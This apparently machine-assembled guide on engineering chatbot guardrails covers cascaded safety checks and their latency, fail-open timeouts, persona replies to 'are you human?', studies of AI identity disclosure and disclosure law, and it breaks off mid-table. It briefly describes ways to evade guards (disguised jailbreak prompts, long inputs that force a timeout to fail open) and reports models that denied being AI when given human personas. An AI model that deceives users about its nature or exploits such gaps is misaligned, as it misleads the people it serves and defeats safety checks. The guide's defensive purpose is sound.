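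This treatment suits attempts to manipulate the model. It would be a serious mistake with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, because everything the chatbot says afterwards should take that message into account. Ordinary insults can usually stay too, since the model needs them to interpret a later apology. The team should keep all the original messages in a separate log. Airbnb's guard takes repeat offences into account, which it could not do if the edited conversation were the only record.

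## Ordering the checks to limit delay and cost

Running the most accurate check on every message is simple but can be slow and expensive. At DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, it would have meant more than 4 million calls a day to a language model that takes 2 to 10 seconds to answer, according to *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk by Pereira. Nearly all of those messages are harmless, so a cheap check can clear most of them, and only the rest need to go to the language model.

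### How a cascade decides

Each check in a cascade gives a message a score, then clears it, flags it or passes it on. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a cascade called GuardChain with this rule:

- score below 0.35: let the message through
- score above 0.65: block it
- anything in between: pass it to the next check

The threshold here is 0.5, and the margin is the 0.15 on either side of it. A wider margin passes on more messages.

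GuardChain first checks messages against patterns for common attack phrases. It then uses LightGBM, a decision-tree classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and classifies messages mostly by their words and letter sequences. The last check is Mamba, a small language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). On 5,924 test prompts, including both jailbreaks and harmless requests, the patterns settled 18%, LightGBM 80% and Mamba the remaining 2%.

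Not every check needs all three options. The last check has no later check to pass messages to, so it uses a single threshold. A word list can flag a message, but the absence of a match is no reason to clear one. By contrast, DoorDash's first check can clear a message but can't block one.

### Adding up the delay

Every message goes through the first check, and only some go further. The average delay is therefore each check's time multiplied by the share of messages that reach it, added together:

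mean delay = t₁ + r₂·t₂ + r₃·t₃

Suppose patterns take 1 ms, a classifier takes 15 ms and a guard model takes 200 ms. All messages go through the patterns, 95% reach the classifier and 8% reach the guard model:

1 + 0.95 × 15 + 0.08 × 200 = 1 + 14.25 + 16 = 31.25 ms

That is less than a sixth of the guard model's own time, but no user actually waits 31 ms:

| Check that settles the message | Share of messages | Delay |
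|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 5% | 1 ms |
| Classifier | 87% | 16 ms |
| Guard model | 8% | 216 ms |

Companies often set delay targets at the 90th percentile, the delay that 90% of messages stay within. Here it is 16 ms, so the cascade would meet a target of 100 ms even though one message in 12 takes more than 200 ms. If the share of messages reaching the guard model rose from 8% to 12%, the mean would rise only to 39 ms, but the 90th percentile would rise to 216 ms. A team that tracks only the mean or only the 90th percentile can therefore miss a problem.

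### When the cascade is slower than its slowest check

Putting a fast check in front of a slow one saves time on average only if

t₁ + r·t₂ < t₂, or r < 1 − t₁ ÷ t₂

where r is the share passed on. With a 15 ms classifier in front of a 200 ms guard model, r can be as high as 92.5%. But if the "fast" check is slower than the one behind it, no value of r is low enough.

GuardChain would have been faster and more accurate if it had sent every prompt straight to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues timed it on a 32-core server with an Nvidia A100 GPU. On the mixed test prompts, GuardChain averaged 32.8 ms, compared with 24.3 ms for Mamba alone and 49.4 ms for LightGBM alone. Its F1 was 0.911, compared with 0.960 for Mamba alone.

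The cascade saves money. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with Mamba. Their estimates are rough because they combined rental prices for small cloud machines with timings from more powerful ones, and assumed that a machine handles one request at a time. A busy GPU can process many requests together, which makes each one cheaper.

A support vector machine, which classifies a message by a weighted sum of its features, would have been a simpler, faster and cheaper first check. It took 3.4 ms, cost an estimated $0.17 per million requests and was nearly as accurate as LightGBM. With a margin of 0.15, it sent fewer than 8% of the mixed prompts on to the next stage, which would put the average delay at about 5 ms.

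Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, timed a cascade for Chinese questions about law and compliance. Its first check took 38.91 ms on an Intel Xeon processor, while the deeper model took 21.77 ms on a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. Of 130 test questions, the first check passed on 7, or 5.38%. Handing a question over to the accelerator took another 28.80 ms, so the average was:

38.91 + 0.0538 × (28.80 + 21.77) = 41.63 ms

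The cascade takes almost twice as long as the deeper model's 21.77 ms, but that figure appears to leave out the handover. If every question needed a handover, the deeper model alone would take 50.57 ms, 9 ms longer than the cascade. Developers should therefore time the connections between checks as well as the checks themselves.

Published averages are worth recalculating too. Chen also reports an average of 14.27 ms for a version whose first check uses stored features, takes 10.5 ms and passes 33.7% of questions to the deeper model. This average seems to leave out the first check's time for the questions passed on, and including it gives 17.8 ms. Majhi and colleagues' estimate of $3.58 per million requests for GuardChain on unfamiliar attacks seems to leave out the first check's cost in the same way, and including it gives about $4.15.

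### How wide to make the margin

The right margin depends on where a classifier's scores fall. Majhi and colleagues also tried GuardChain on a large set of comments, 8% of them toxic. LightGBM's best threshold for this task was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered every score from 0 to 0.30. Nearly all the harmless comments scored in that range, and the cascade sent 99.5% of all comments on to the second model. This raised the mean delay to 74.5 ms, compared with 58.6 ms for a margin of 0.05.

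Mamba also detected toxicity poorly, with only 18% of its flags correct. Its later training on jailbreaks had overwritten much of what it had learned about toxic comments. Oddly, the F1 reported for the whole cascade rose slightly with the wider margin, from 0.773 to 0.797. Majhi and colleagues recommend a separate margin for each task. It also makes sense to confirm that the slower check is better at the task before passing anything to it.

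A wide margin helps more when the first check has low confidence on unfamiliar text. In another test, Majhi and colleagues disguised the prompts with typing errors, invisible characters and lookalikes such as "@" for "a". The support vector machine was the first check and Mamba the second. The delays in the table are estimates based on the time each model takes on its own.

| Margin | Share passed to Mamba | F1 | Estimated mean delay |
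|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.1% | 0.49 | 6 ms |
| 0.15 | 19.3% | 0.59 | 10 ms |
| 0.25 | 35.9% | 0.72 | 14 ms |
| 0.35 | 54.6% | 0.82 | 18 ms |

The first check is so fast that the cascade still takes less time than Mamba's 24 ms when that check forwards more than half the prompts. But Mamba alone scored 0.93 on disguised prompts, so for a chatbot likely to receive many of them, the remaining 6 ms saving would come with a large loss in detection.

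A margin doesn't catch mistakes that the first check makes with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks from collections that weren't used to train LightGBM. LightGBM cleared 72% of them with high confidence, because it gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data. Running Mamba after LightGBM raised the share of attacks caught only from 28% to 40%, while Mamba alone caught 97.5%. But Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test.

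DoorDash had the same problem with abbreviations. Its language model could interpret abusive ones but never received them, because the first check cleared them. Pereira had to collect examples and retrain the first check.

A team can look for such gaps by sending a random sample of cleared messages to the slower check in the background, without delaying anyone. Sampling one message in a thousand would give DoorDash about 4,000 extra judgements a day.

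Majhi and colleagues also replaced the fixed margin with a small model that selects which prompts to pass on, using the first check's score and features such as length. On familiar prompts, this raised F1 from 0.971 to 0.980 while passing on 1.1% of them. On disguised prompts, it did worse than a fixed margin (0.31 against 0.39) because it had learned to rely on the first check's score. A fixed margin is the safer choice for a public chatbot, where people will disguise their prompts.

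### Combining coverage and false flags

Suppose either of two checks can flag a message. The message gets through only if both miss it. The grammar for "are you a robot?" questions had a recall of 0.476, and the BERT classifier 0.937. If their misses are independent, their combined recall is:

1 − (1 − 0.476) × (1 − 0.937) = 1 − 0.524 × 0.063 = 0.967

BERT missed 9 of the 143 test questions. The grammar would catch between zero and about four of those, and if it catches none, combined recall stays at 0.937. The true number is probably closer to zero, because BERT learned from the grammar's phrasings and is unlikely to miss many of them. To find out, a team has to run both checks on the same messages and count the misses they share.

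False flags combine in the same way. If one check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and another wrongly flags 2%, together they flag 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%, if their errors are independent. If the second check also flags every harmless message that the first one flags, the total is 2%.

An extra check can add more false flags than correct ones. *Persona Guardrail* describes a guard at Uber that compares each message with a list of things the assistant is meant to do. In a benchmark, this list alone had a recall of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised recall to 98.0% and the false-positive rate to 8.2%. If 300 of every 10,000 messages needed blocking, the second list would catch about 8 more of them and block about 446 more harmless ones.

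When the guard acts only on messages that both checks flag, false flags become rarer, but a miss by either check lets a bad message through. If the first check flags 95% of bad messages and sends them to the second, which flags 90% of those, combined recall is 85.5%, lower than that of either check. The first check should therefore have a very low threshold. Its false flags take some time and computing, but they never cause a refusal on their own. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work this way.

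### DoorDash's two versions

SafeChat, DoorDash's system for screening messages between customers and couriers, also requires two checks to agree before it blocks anything. Screening a chatbot's input is much the same problem. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a company blog post published before the talk, describes how the system developed.

The first version had three layers. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, cheap language model then cleared most of the rest, leaving 0.2% for a slower, more precise model. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

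After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples from this system. It used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers. According to the blog post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone. Most messages take less than 300 ms, and those it passes on take up to 3 seconds.

The 2026 talk gives looser figures, with "less than 10%" of messages going to the language model and a target of under 100 ms at the 90th percentile for the first layer. The share passed on greatly affects the bill. At 4 million messages a day, 0.2% is 8,000 model calls and 10% is 400,000. If the first layer takes 300 ms and the language model adds 2.7 seconds, the average delay is 305 ms at 0.2% and 570 ms at 10%. QCon AI's *After It Works* describes Alchemy, DoorDash's moderation platform for many kinds of content, and estimates that about 90% of content never reaches the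 expensive layers.

Because the language model returns scores and not just a verdict, DoorDash can match its response to the severity of the message. It censors a swear word but delivers the message, blocks an insult, and after a threat lets the person affected cancel the order without charge. Low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by half after the launch. This before-and-after comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the cascade.

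The cheap layer also needs upkeep. DoorDash spent about the first six weeks only collecting data, and it had trained the classifier nine times by the time of the talk. For a chatbot that gets a few thousand messages a day, sending every message to a guard model would probably be cheaper.

### Why some replies are slow anyway

Delays also vary when every message goes through the same steps. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that turns a message into a list of numbers and passes them to a small classifier. In a test of 100 prompts on a Tesla T4, an older and widely available GPU, the guard with the simplest classifier had a median delay of 40.85 ms, a mean of 53.17 ms and a 99th percentile of 325.80 ms.

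Ahmed and colleagues mention irregular GPU scheduling and the software's periodic clearing of memory as possible causes of the slow cases. There is no second stage that could explain them. With only 100 prompts, the 99th percentile depends on one or two requests, so it could be quite different in another run. The 37.6 ms that Ahmed and colleagues advertise as "end-to-end" is the sum of separately timed parts for a version with a different classifier, and the measured mean for that version was 54.88 ms. They also suggest passing prompts near the threshold to a slower model or a person, which would make the slowest replies even slower.

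Uber set a target of under 100 ms at the 90th percentile for each call to its guard model. On one accelerator handling between 5 and 50 requests a second, the median latency was 19 to 25 ms and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 ms to 104 ms, passing 100 ms at 30 requests a second. These times exclude network delays and the rest of the application.

Each turn needs two calls, one to check the user's message and one to check the reply. If a tenth of calls were slow and the delays were independent, 19% of turns would include at least one slow call. A team that cares about the total delay should therefore set its target for the whole turn rather than for each call.

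Uber also tried a cascade, in which a quick comparison with stored examples settled the clear cases and a language model judged the rest. The cascade was accurate, but the team would have had to maintain both the model and a database of examples for each assistant, so Uber chose the language model alone.

In Uber's comparison, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters had a median latency of 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose a model with about 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It had a median latency of 95 ms and approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. Two ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were both slower and less accurate on legitimate requests.

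Spoken conversation leaves less room for delay, because users soon take silence for a fault and there is no typing indicator to reassure them. THAURUS, the Madrid team's voice chatbot, had many steps besides its safety checks. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues timed the model that identified each message's topic on an Nvidia RTX 3090. It took 27 ms to choose among 11 topics, 39 ms to choose among 21, and another 19 ms to pick a subtopic. Each step is short, but a dozen in a row would delay the generator by more than a third of a second.

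### Running checks at the same time

A chatbot can start writing its reply while the input check is still running, as long as it doesn't release any text until the check clears the message. Suppose the check takes 200 ms and the model needs 600 ms for its first sentence. Running them together takes 600 ms instead of 800 ms, so the check adds no delay. If the check flags 3% of messages, the developer discards the start of 3% of replies, which wastes little computation for most chatbots.

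Running the guard and the model at the same time doesn't work when the model can act as well as write. Uber's guard has to finish before the assistant starts because a payment or booking, unlike text, can't be held back once the assistant has made it. A developer could still let the assistant look things up during the check, as long as it waits for the result before changing anything.

Running the checks in parallel is less attractive when their speeds differ widely. If the patterns, classifier and guard model from the earlier example all started together, every message would wait for the guard model. The slowest 8% of messages would save 16 ms, but the mean delay would rise from 31 ms to 200 ms. The developer would also pay for 12.5 times as many guard-model calls. Running checks in parallel makes more sense when their speeds are similar, as with one classifier for abuse and another for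 personal data.

An output check cannot start until the model has written some of the reply, so its delay is harder to hide. However, it can check one sentence while the model writes the next.

### Storing work the guard has already done

Much of a guard model's input is the same for every request. At Uber, the instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input, and the rest is the message or reply. The server processes the fixed part once, stores the result and reuses it for later requests. The model outputs a single token, so there is little left to compute. This is a large part of why a 30-billion-parameter model can answer in about 20 ms.

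The server saves processing by reusing a stored result, but only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old, so the policy has to come first and the user's message last. A timestamp or customer name at the top would force the server to process everything again.

A guard can also store results for whole messages. In Chen's tests, a model with 8 billion parameters took 45.78 ms for a new input, while looking up a stored result took 0.60 ms. This helps with messages that people send often, such as "hello" and "are you a robot?"

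If a check reads the previous messages, the guard can reuse a stored verdict only when both the new message and the previous ones match, which is rare after the first turn or two. Reusing a verdict on "I agree with you!" without comparing the context would bring back the errors that context was meant to prevent. The guard should also discard its stored verdicts whenever the policy, model or threshold changes.

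### When a check doesn't answer in time

Any check that runs before the user gets a reply needs a time limit. Developers have to decide whether to block the message when time runs out (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

Suppose a chatbot handles a million messages, 8% of them reach the guard model, and 1% of those calls time out. That leaves 800 messages without a verdict. If 30% of them need intervention, failing open lets those 240 through, and failing closed blocks the 560 harmless ones. Failing closed is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrong block.

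Usually neither extreme is necessary, because the guard still has the score from the earlier check. It can drop the margin and apply a single threshold to that score, which would separate some of the 240 from the 560.

A system can also have a backup check. When DoorDash's servers fail, SafeChat switches to an outside vendor, which is slower but, in Pereira's words, "better than nothing". The company's platform can also try a different language model if one is down, and retry when a model returns an answer in the wrong format. Each retry takes time, so DoorDash limits how long each step can take when a user is waiting. A slow backup therefore needs a longer limit, or it will time out.

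Failing open is risky if users can cause the timeout. An attacker could paste in a very long text, or write a message that stalls a badly designed regular expression, and then put the real request at the end. Uber avoids this by rejecting any input over a fixed length before it reaches the guard model. This rejects 2.1% of its traffic, but Uber reports a false-block rate of under 1%, so that rate presumably excludes these rejections. Some of those users have probably just pasted in a long email, and asking them to shorten it would help them more than a refusal.

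A long outage of a check is different from an occasional timeout, because failing closed would take the whole chatbot offline and failing open would leave it without that check for hours. A general-purpose chatbot with a safety-trained model and a working output check can reasonably stay up. A banking assistant could keep answering questions but stop making payments until the check is back. If a timeout follows a message that might be about suicide, the chatbot should show the helplines without waiting for the check's result.

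## Writing persona-based replies to expected questions

When a check blocks a message from reaching the generative model, the chatbot's reply has to come from somewhere else. Developers can write replies in advance for questions about the chatbot itself, because users keep asking the same few: whether it is human, who made it, what it feels and whom it votes for.

### Which questions need a fixed reply

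A fixed reply makes sense when many users ask the question, the right answer doesn't depend on the rest of the conversation, and a wrong answer would mislead someone or embarrass the company. "Are you human?" meets all three conditions. "What's your favourite film?" meets the first two, so a fixed answer may suit a socialbot, but in a bank's assistant the model can answer it.

| Question | What can go wrong if the model answers | Possible reply |
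|---|---|---|
| Are you human? | It says yes | "I'm an AI chatbot, not a person." |
| Who made you? | It names the wrong company | "Example Ltd built me." |
| Do you have feelings? | It claims to be lonely or in love | "I'm a program. I can talk about feelings, but I don't claim to have any." |
| Who do you vote for? | It picks a party | "I can't vote, and I don't take sides. Which issue matters most to you?" |

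Each reply should answer only the question it was written for. In labelling their examples, Gros and colleagues counted "are you a nice person?" as a question about being human, but not "are you a mother?", "do you have feelings?" or "do you have a processor?" Replying "I'm a chatbot" to any of the last three would leave the question unanswered. They labelled "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" as ambiguous. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a study of how models identify themselves, similarly limits its simplest category to direct questions that need no inference. The generative model can answer other questions, as long as its instructions describe the persona.

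### Linking a question to approved replies

Developers usually group all the phrasings of a question under one name, called an intent, and attach several approved replies to it:

```
intent: ask_if_human
replies:
  A: "I'm an AI chatbot, not a person. {maker} built me."
  B: "You're talking to an AI made by {maker}."
  C: "I'm an AI chatbot, and I can help with {task}."
fallback: "I'm an AI chatbot, not a person."
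```

When a message matches the intent, the software picks a reply and fills the slots, which are the names in curly brackets. If the company changes its name, the team edits one value to update every reply. If a slot has no value, the software sends the fallback so that users don't see "{maker} built me".

None of these replies starts with "yes" or "no", because "are you human?" and "are you a robot?" belong to the same intent but have opposite answers. If a reply has slots filled with user input, the guard should check those values first, because someone who gives an insult as their name can make the bot repeat it inside an approved sentence.

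A bot that picks at random from three replies will give the same one twice in a row a third of the time. Shuffling the list and working through it avoids this, provided the software tracks its place in each conversation and doesn't start a new shuffle with the reply it just used.

When a bot rotates through several replies to the same question, only the wording should change. If one reply names *Casablanca* as the bot's favourite film, the others have to name it too. Repetition is less of a problem for the identity question, because a user who asks twice probably doubts the first answer, and it is better to repeat that answer plainly than to make a joke.

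### How assistants answered in 2021

In January 2021, Gros and colleagues tested 100 phrasings of "are you a robot?" on Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and Blender (a smaller version of Facebook's BlenderBot). Half the phrasings came from people they had surveyed and half from their grammar. They typed every question, so speech recognition couldn't affect the results. They also tested a second version of Blender whose persona included the line "i am a chatbot that knows i am not a person."

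| Response | Alexa | Google Assistant | Blender | Blender with non-human persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it was not human | 15 | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| On topic, but no confirmation | 1 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 62 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant | 20 | 14 | 10 | 27 |
| Denied being a machine | 2 | 0 | 70 | 28 |

Alexa's record is worse than it looks, because 13 of its 15 confirmations used a whimsical line in which Alexa compares itself to the aurora borealis. The line implies that Alexa isn't human but doesn't mention a machine. When asked whether it was actually a human, Alexa once recommended an add-on called "Our Little Secret".

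Blender usually claimed to be human, probably because it had learned from conversations between people, who say they are human when asked. The persona helped much less than the 43 confirmations suggest, because the bot still claimed to be human in 53 of 100 replies. These were the 28 outright denials and 25 of the 27 incoherent replies, which described the persona but also claimed to be human. In another reply, the bot correctly said it was a machine but named Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, as its creator, although the persona gave the maker as "example.com". The test conditions were favourable, because the question came in the first turn, immediately after the persona.

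Gros and colleagues warn against concluding that Alexa hid its nature 85% of the time, because the test gives rare and common phrasings equal weight. If half of the people who ask use the words "Are you human?", an assistant that handles this question and 15% of the others would confirm that it is not human 57.5% of the time. The test therefore measures how well a system recognises varied wording, not how many users it misleads.

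### Which reply people prefer

Gros and colleagues also asked people to rate possible replies on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant saw 20 short exchanges between a human and a chatbot, 8 about being a robot and the rest ordinary small talk. After removing careless raters, the team had 96 ratings of each reply.

| Reply | Appropriate | Trustworthy | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human." | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
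| "Sorry, I don't know." | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Alexa's aurora line | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| "I am a chatbot." | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus the maker | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| The same, plus the purpose | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| The same, plus maker and purpose | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus maker, purpose and how to report a problem | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The clear replies were about equally appropriate and trustworthy, although the team had expected the one with both maker and purpose to do best. "I am a chatbot" seemed a little less friendly than the longer clear replies, so a developer who wants to sound warmer can add a few words about what the bot does, without trying to be witty. The aurora line was no friendlier than "I am a chatbot" and much less trustworthy.

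The raters knew that "I am human" was false because the speaker was labelled "Chatbot", so the reply's low score is weak evidence of how users would react to the same lie in practice. A user who believed it might find it perfectly appropriate. A company therefore can't use user ratings to find out whether its bot is deceiving people.

### Four answers to one question

A generative model without a fixed answer may invent a new one each time. For *Automatic Detection of Inconsistencies in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2022), Mira Prats, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues asked four chatbots 15 questions, such as "What is your job?", in a total of 107 wordings. Four people then counted how many different answers each chatbot gave to the same question. The average was 4.0, and even the most consistent chatbot averaged 3.7. Depending on the wording, chatbots said they had a son and a daughter, had two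 boys and a girl, or didn't want children.

The team proposed a way to find these contradictions in a chatbot's logs:

1. Sort the questions by topic.
2. Convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group questions whose numbers are close together.
3. Collect the answers to each group, leaving out any that have little to do with the question.
4. Convert the answers into numbers too, and try dividing them into two clusters, then three, and so on.
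5. Choose the number of clusters that fits best, and treat it as the number of different answers.
6. Find the answer closest to the centre of them all, and use it to guide the chatbot's future replies.

Step 5 uses a measure called the silhouette coefficient. For each answer, a is its average distance from the other answers in its cluster, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster:

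silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A value near 1 means the answer clearly belongs in its cluster, and a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The method picks the number of clusters that puts the most answers above the average value.

The method grouped questions well, finding 13 of the 15, but counted answers poorly. The mean squared error was 3.4, so the count was typically wrong by almost two when the true average was only four. The human counts had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so guessing "four" every time would have given a lower mean squared error, about 2.9.

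Mira Prats and colleagues traced some of the errors to similar wording. Answers that name different favourite bands, such as The Killers and The Who, can be represented by nearly the same numbers if the rest of the wording is similar, even though the name is all that matters for a persona. A current language model could compare the two answers directly and would presumably notice the different names.

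The most typical reply in a group is also a poor choice for the official answer. Most of the replies about children described a family, so the typical one would still give a program a son and a daughter. It makes more sense to use the groups to find which personal questions users ask and where the bot contradicts itself, then have a person write the answer. The team should also add that answer to the model's instructions. Otherwise the fixed reply may name *Casablanca*, while the model may name a different film when the wording of a user's question doesn't match the intent.

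Persona replies need to be honest as well as consistent, since a bot can tell the same false story every time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, uses a language model to look for invented biography, such as "when I was younger" or "my weekend". Claiming a favourite film is less misleading than claiming a childhood, but it might also fail a strict reading of that test. A safer persona can have tastes without a life story, as in "I'm a program, so I've never been to a cinema, but I love talking about *Casablanca*."

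### Personas that mislead or reinforce stereotypes

Some researchers object to personas because human-like signals affect people even when they know the system isn't human. Gros and colleagues discuss "dishonest anthropomorphism", the design of machines that give false human signals to exploit people's reactions. An example from earlier work is a robot that covers its eyes while a camera in its neck keeps recording. Gros and colleagues list unhealthy trust and deceptive persuasion among the possible harms, and think a clear statement that the system is an AI might reduce them.

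*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) ranks systems by whether they are presented as humanlike, as having agency (acting on intentions) or as having a self. Each level includes the ones before it. A human voice or face doesn't by itself change a chatbot's level. By this standard, developers should check what each persona line implies about the chatbot. For example, "I've been thinking about you" implies a self with an inner life between conversations, but "welcome back" doesn't.

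Another criticism is that personas can spread stereotypes about women. The best-known version is in UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a reply that Apple's Siri used to give to a sexist insult. UNESCO argued that assistants with female voices and names, which obey every command and deflect abuse with a joke, reinforce the idea that women are docile and eager to please. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and have them announce at the start of a conversation that they aren't human.

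Companies have changed some of this. Apple had already replaced the line about blushing with a flat statement that Siri didn't know how to respond. In 2021, it stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and had them choose one during setup. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa the same year, and Google labels its assistant's voices by colour instead of gender.

These changes mostly concern the voice, which a text chatbot doesn't have, but its name, avatar and wording can still suggest a cheerful young woman who apologises for everything. How much this affects users' attitudes to real women is hard to measure, and the UNESCO report relied more on argument than on experiments. But removing the suggestion takes little work. A team can read the chatbot's replies aloud under a male name and rewrite any that sound strange.

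### What models say today

Current models understand the identity question easily, but whether they answer it truthfully depends largely on their instructions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) that were told to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model questions like "Are you a bot?" 20 times per question, in separate sessions, and no model ever admitted to being an AI.

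*RealityTest* (2026) covers 17 text models and 6 speech models in several languages, with questions based on how people say they would check. Disclosure rates varied a lot between models, and a single instruction to hide the truth brought even the best below 30%. The wording of the question and the context of the conversation mattered more than the choice of model, so developers can't solve the problem just by switching to one that discloses more often.

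A model with a persona may also fail to disclose that it is an AI, even when nobody has told it to hide this. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gave 16 open models roles such as financial adviser and neurosurgeon, then asked about their knowledge and expertise. In reply to the first question, models in the financial adviser role acknowledged being an AI 35.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% in the neurosurgeon role. The rate across all roles and questions was 22.7%. Adding a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Developers who give a model a persona should include that sentence or a similar one.

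In all three studies, the researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show what an operator can get a model to say, which may differ from what users of a particular companion app hear.

The results support putting a fixed reply in front of the model, because the model's instructions can't change that reply. But the system has to recognise the question first, and *RealityTest* found that in ambiguous situations only 31% of people ask directly. A pattern for "are you human?" would miss the others, some of whom may test the bot with a trick question or remark that it sounds odd. The developer therefore also needs a notice at the start of the conversation and an instruction telling the model to be honest about what it is.

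Companion bots have a further difficulty, because the people most attached to them may never ask whether they are talking to an AI. One test in *EUDAIMONIA* looks for conversations in which the user expresses love or emotional dependence, or believes the bot is sentient, and the assistant doesn't clearly state that it is an AI. A classifier could trigger an identity reply in these cases, but the reply would need gentler wording than "I'm an AI chatbot, not a person", which is a cold answer to "I love you".

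### What the law requires in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they are unusually specific about wording. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though companion bots and bots that give health or financial advice are likely to need reminders. The chatbot must also disclose what it is whenever a user asks or seems likely to be confused, so failing to recognise an oddly spelled "are you a robot?" could become a legal problem.

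Calling the bot an "assistant" is too vague on its own, as is a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs". Alexa's aurora line would presumably fail as well. The exception for cases where the AI is obvious applies only if there is almost no doubt. It covers a coding chatbot only for professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may think come from a person.

The guidelines exclude simple rule-based auto-replies from the law because they aren't AI. A chatbot that mixes prewritten and generated replies must still disclose at least the generated ones, unless a person reviews and sends them. Users can't tell which sentences a person wrote, so labeling the whole conversation is simplest.

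California has several narrower laws. The oldest, from 2018, is *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law). It bans using a bot to deliberately mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses that it is a bot doesn't break this law.

A second law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must give a clear notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers users and can meet their social needs may therefore count as a companion. Customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants don't count as companions.

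Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, will affect persona replies more directly. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027 operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". The same requirement covers simulated romantic interest and suggestions that the child needs to come back often. Operators that don't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, so a greeting like "I missed you!" would be risky even in an app meant for adults.

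A California law on customer service chatbots takes effect in January 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says they are increasingly common "and everybody hates them." The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it isn't if customers are likely to be misled. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

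When a customer asks for a person, these businesses must also make a good-faith effort, during business hours, to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Customers often make this request while asking whether they are talking to a bot. Gros and colleagues give the example "You sound like a bot. Can I talk to a real person?", which a simple detector might mistake for the identity question. Answering only "I'm an AI chatbot" would be honest but would ignore the request, so a customer service bot's identity reply should always say how to reach a human.

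## Answering abuse, sensitive requests and everything else

Some flagged messages are questions about the chatbot, but most are insults, sexual remarks, requests that the chatbot shouldn't answer in full or, occasionally, signs that the user is in danger. Developers can't write a separate reply to each one, so they choose a strategy for each kind and write several replies that follow it.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Example |
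|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Declines to discuss the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that." |
| Redirect | Proposes another subject | "What have you been watching lately?" |
| Ask why | Asks the user to explain the remark | "What made you say that?" |
| Empathise | Acknowledges the feeling behind the message | "That sounds frustrating." |
| Confront | Says that the remark is unacceptable | "That's an insulting thing to say." |
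| Listen | Invites the user to go on, without agreeing | "What bothers you most about them?" |
| Answer in part | Gives only the safe part of the answer | "In general terms, it works like this." |
| Hand over | Passes the request to a person or another model | "I'm transferring you to our support team." |

A single reply can combine several of these. "I'd rather not talk about that. What have you been watching lately?" both avoids and redirects.

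### How onlookers judged replies to abuse

For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) collected replies to abuse from 12 chatbots and assistants, including Alexa and Siri, in the summer of 2018. They added five adult chatbots as a low baseline. The researchers condensed the abuse in 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical messages, most of them sexual. The systems gave 2,441 replies, which 472 crowdworkers rated for appropriateness. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for most reply types.

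| Reply | All messages | After questions about gender or sexuality | After sexualised insults | After sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.420 |
| Joke | 0.429 | 0.440 | – | 0.432 |
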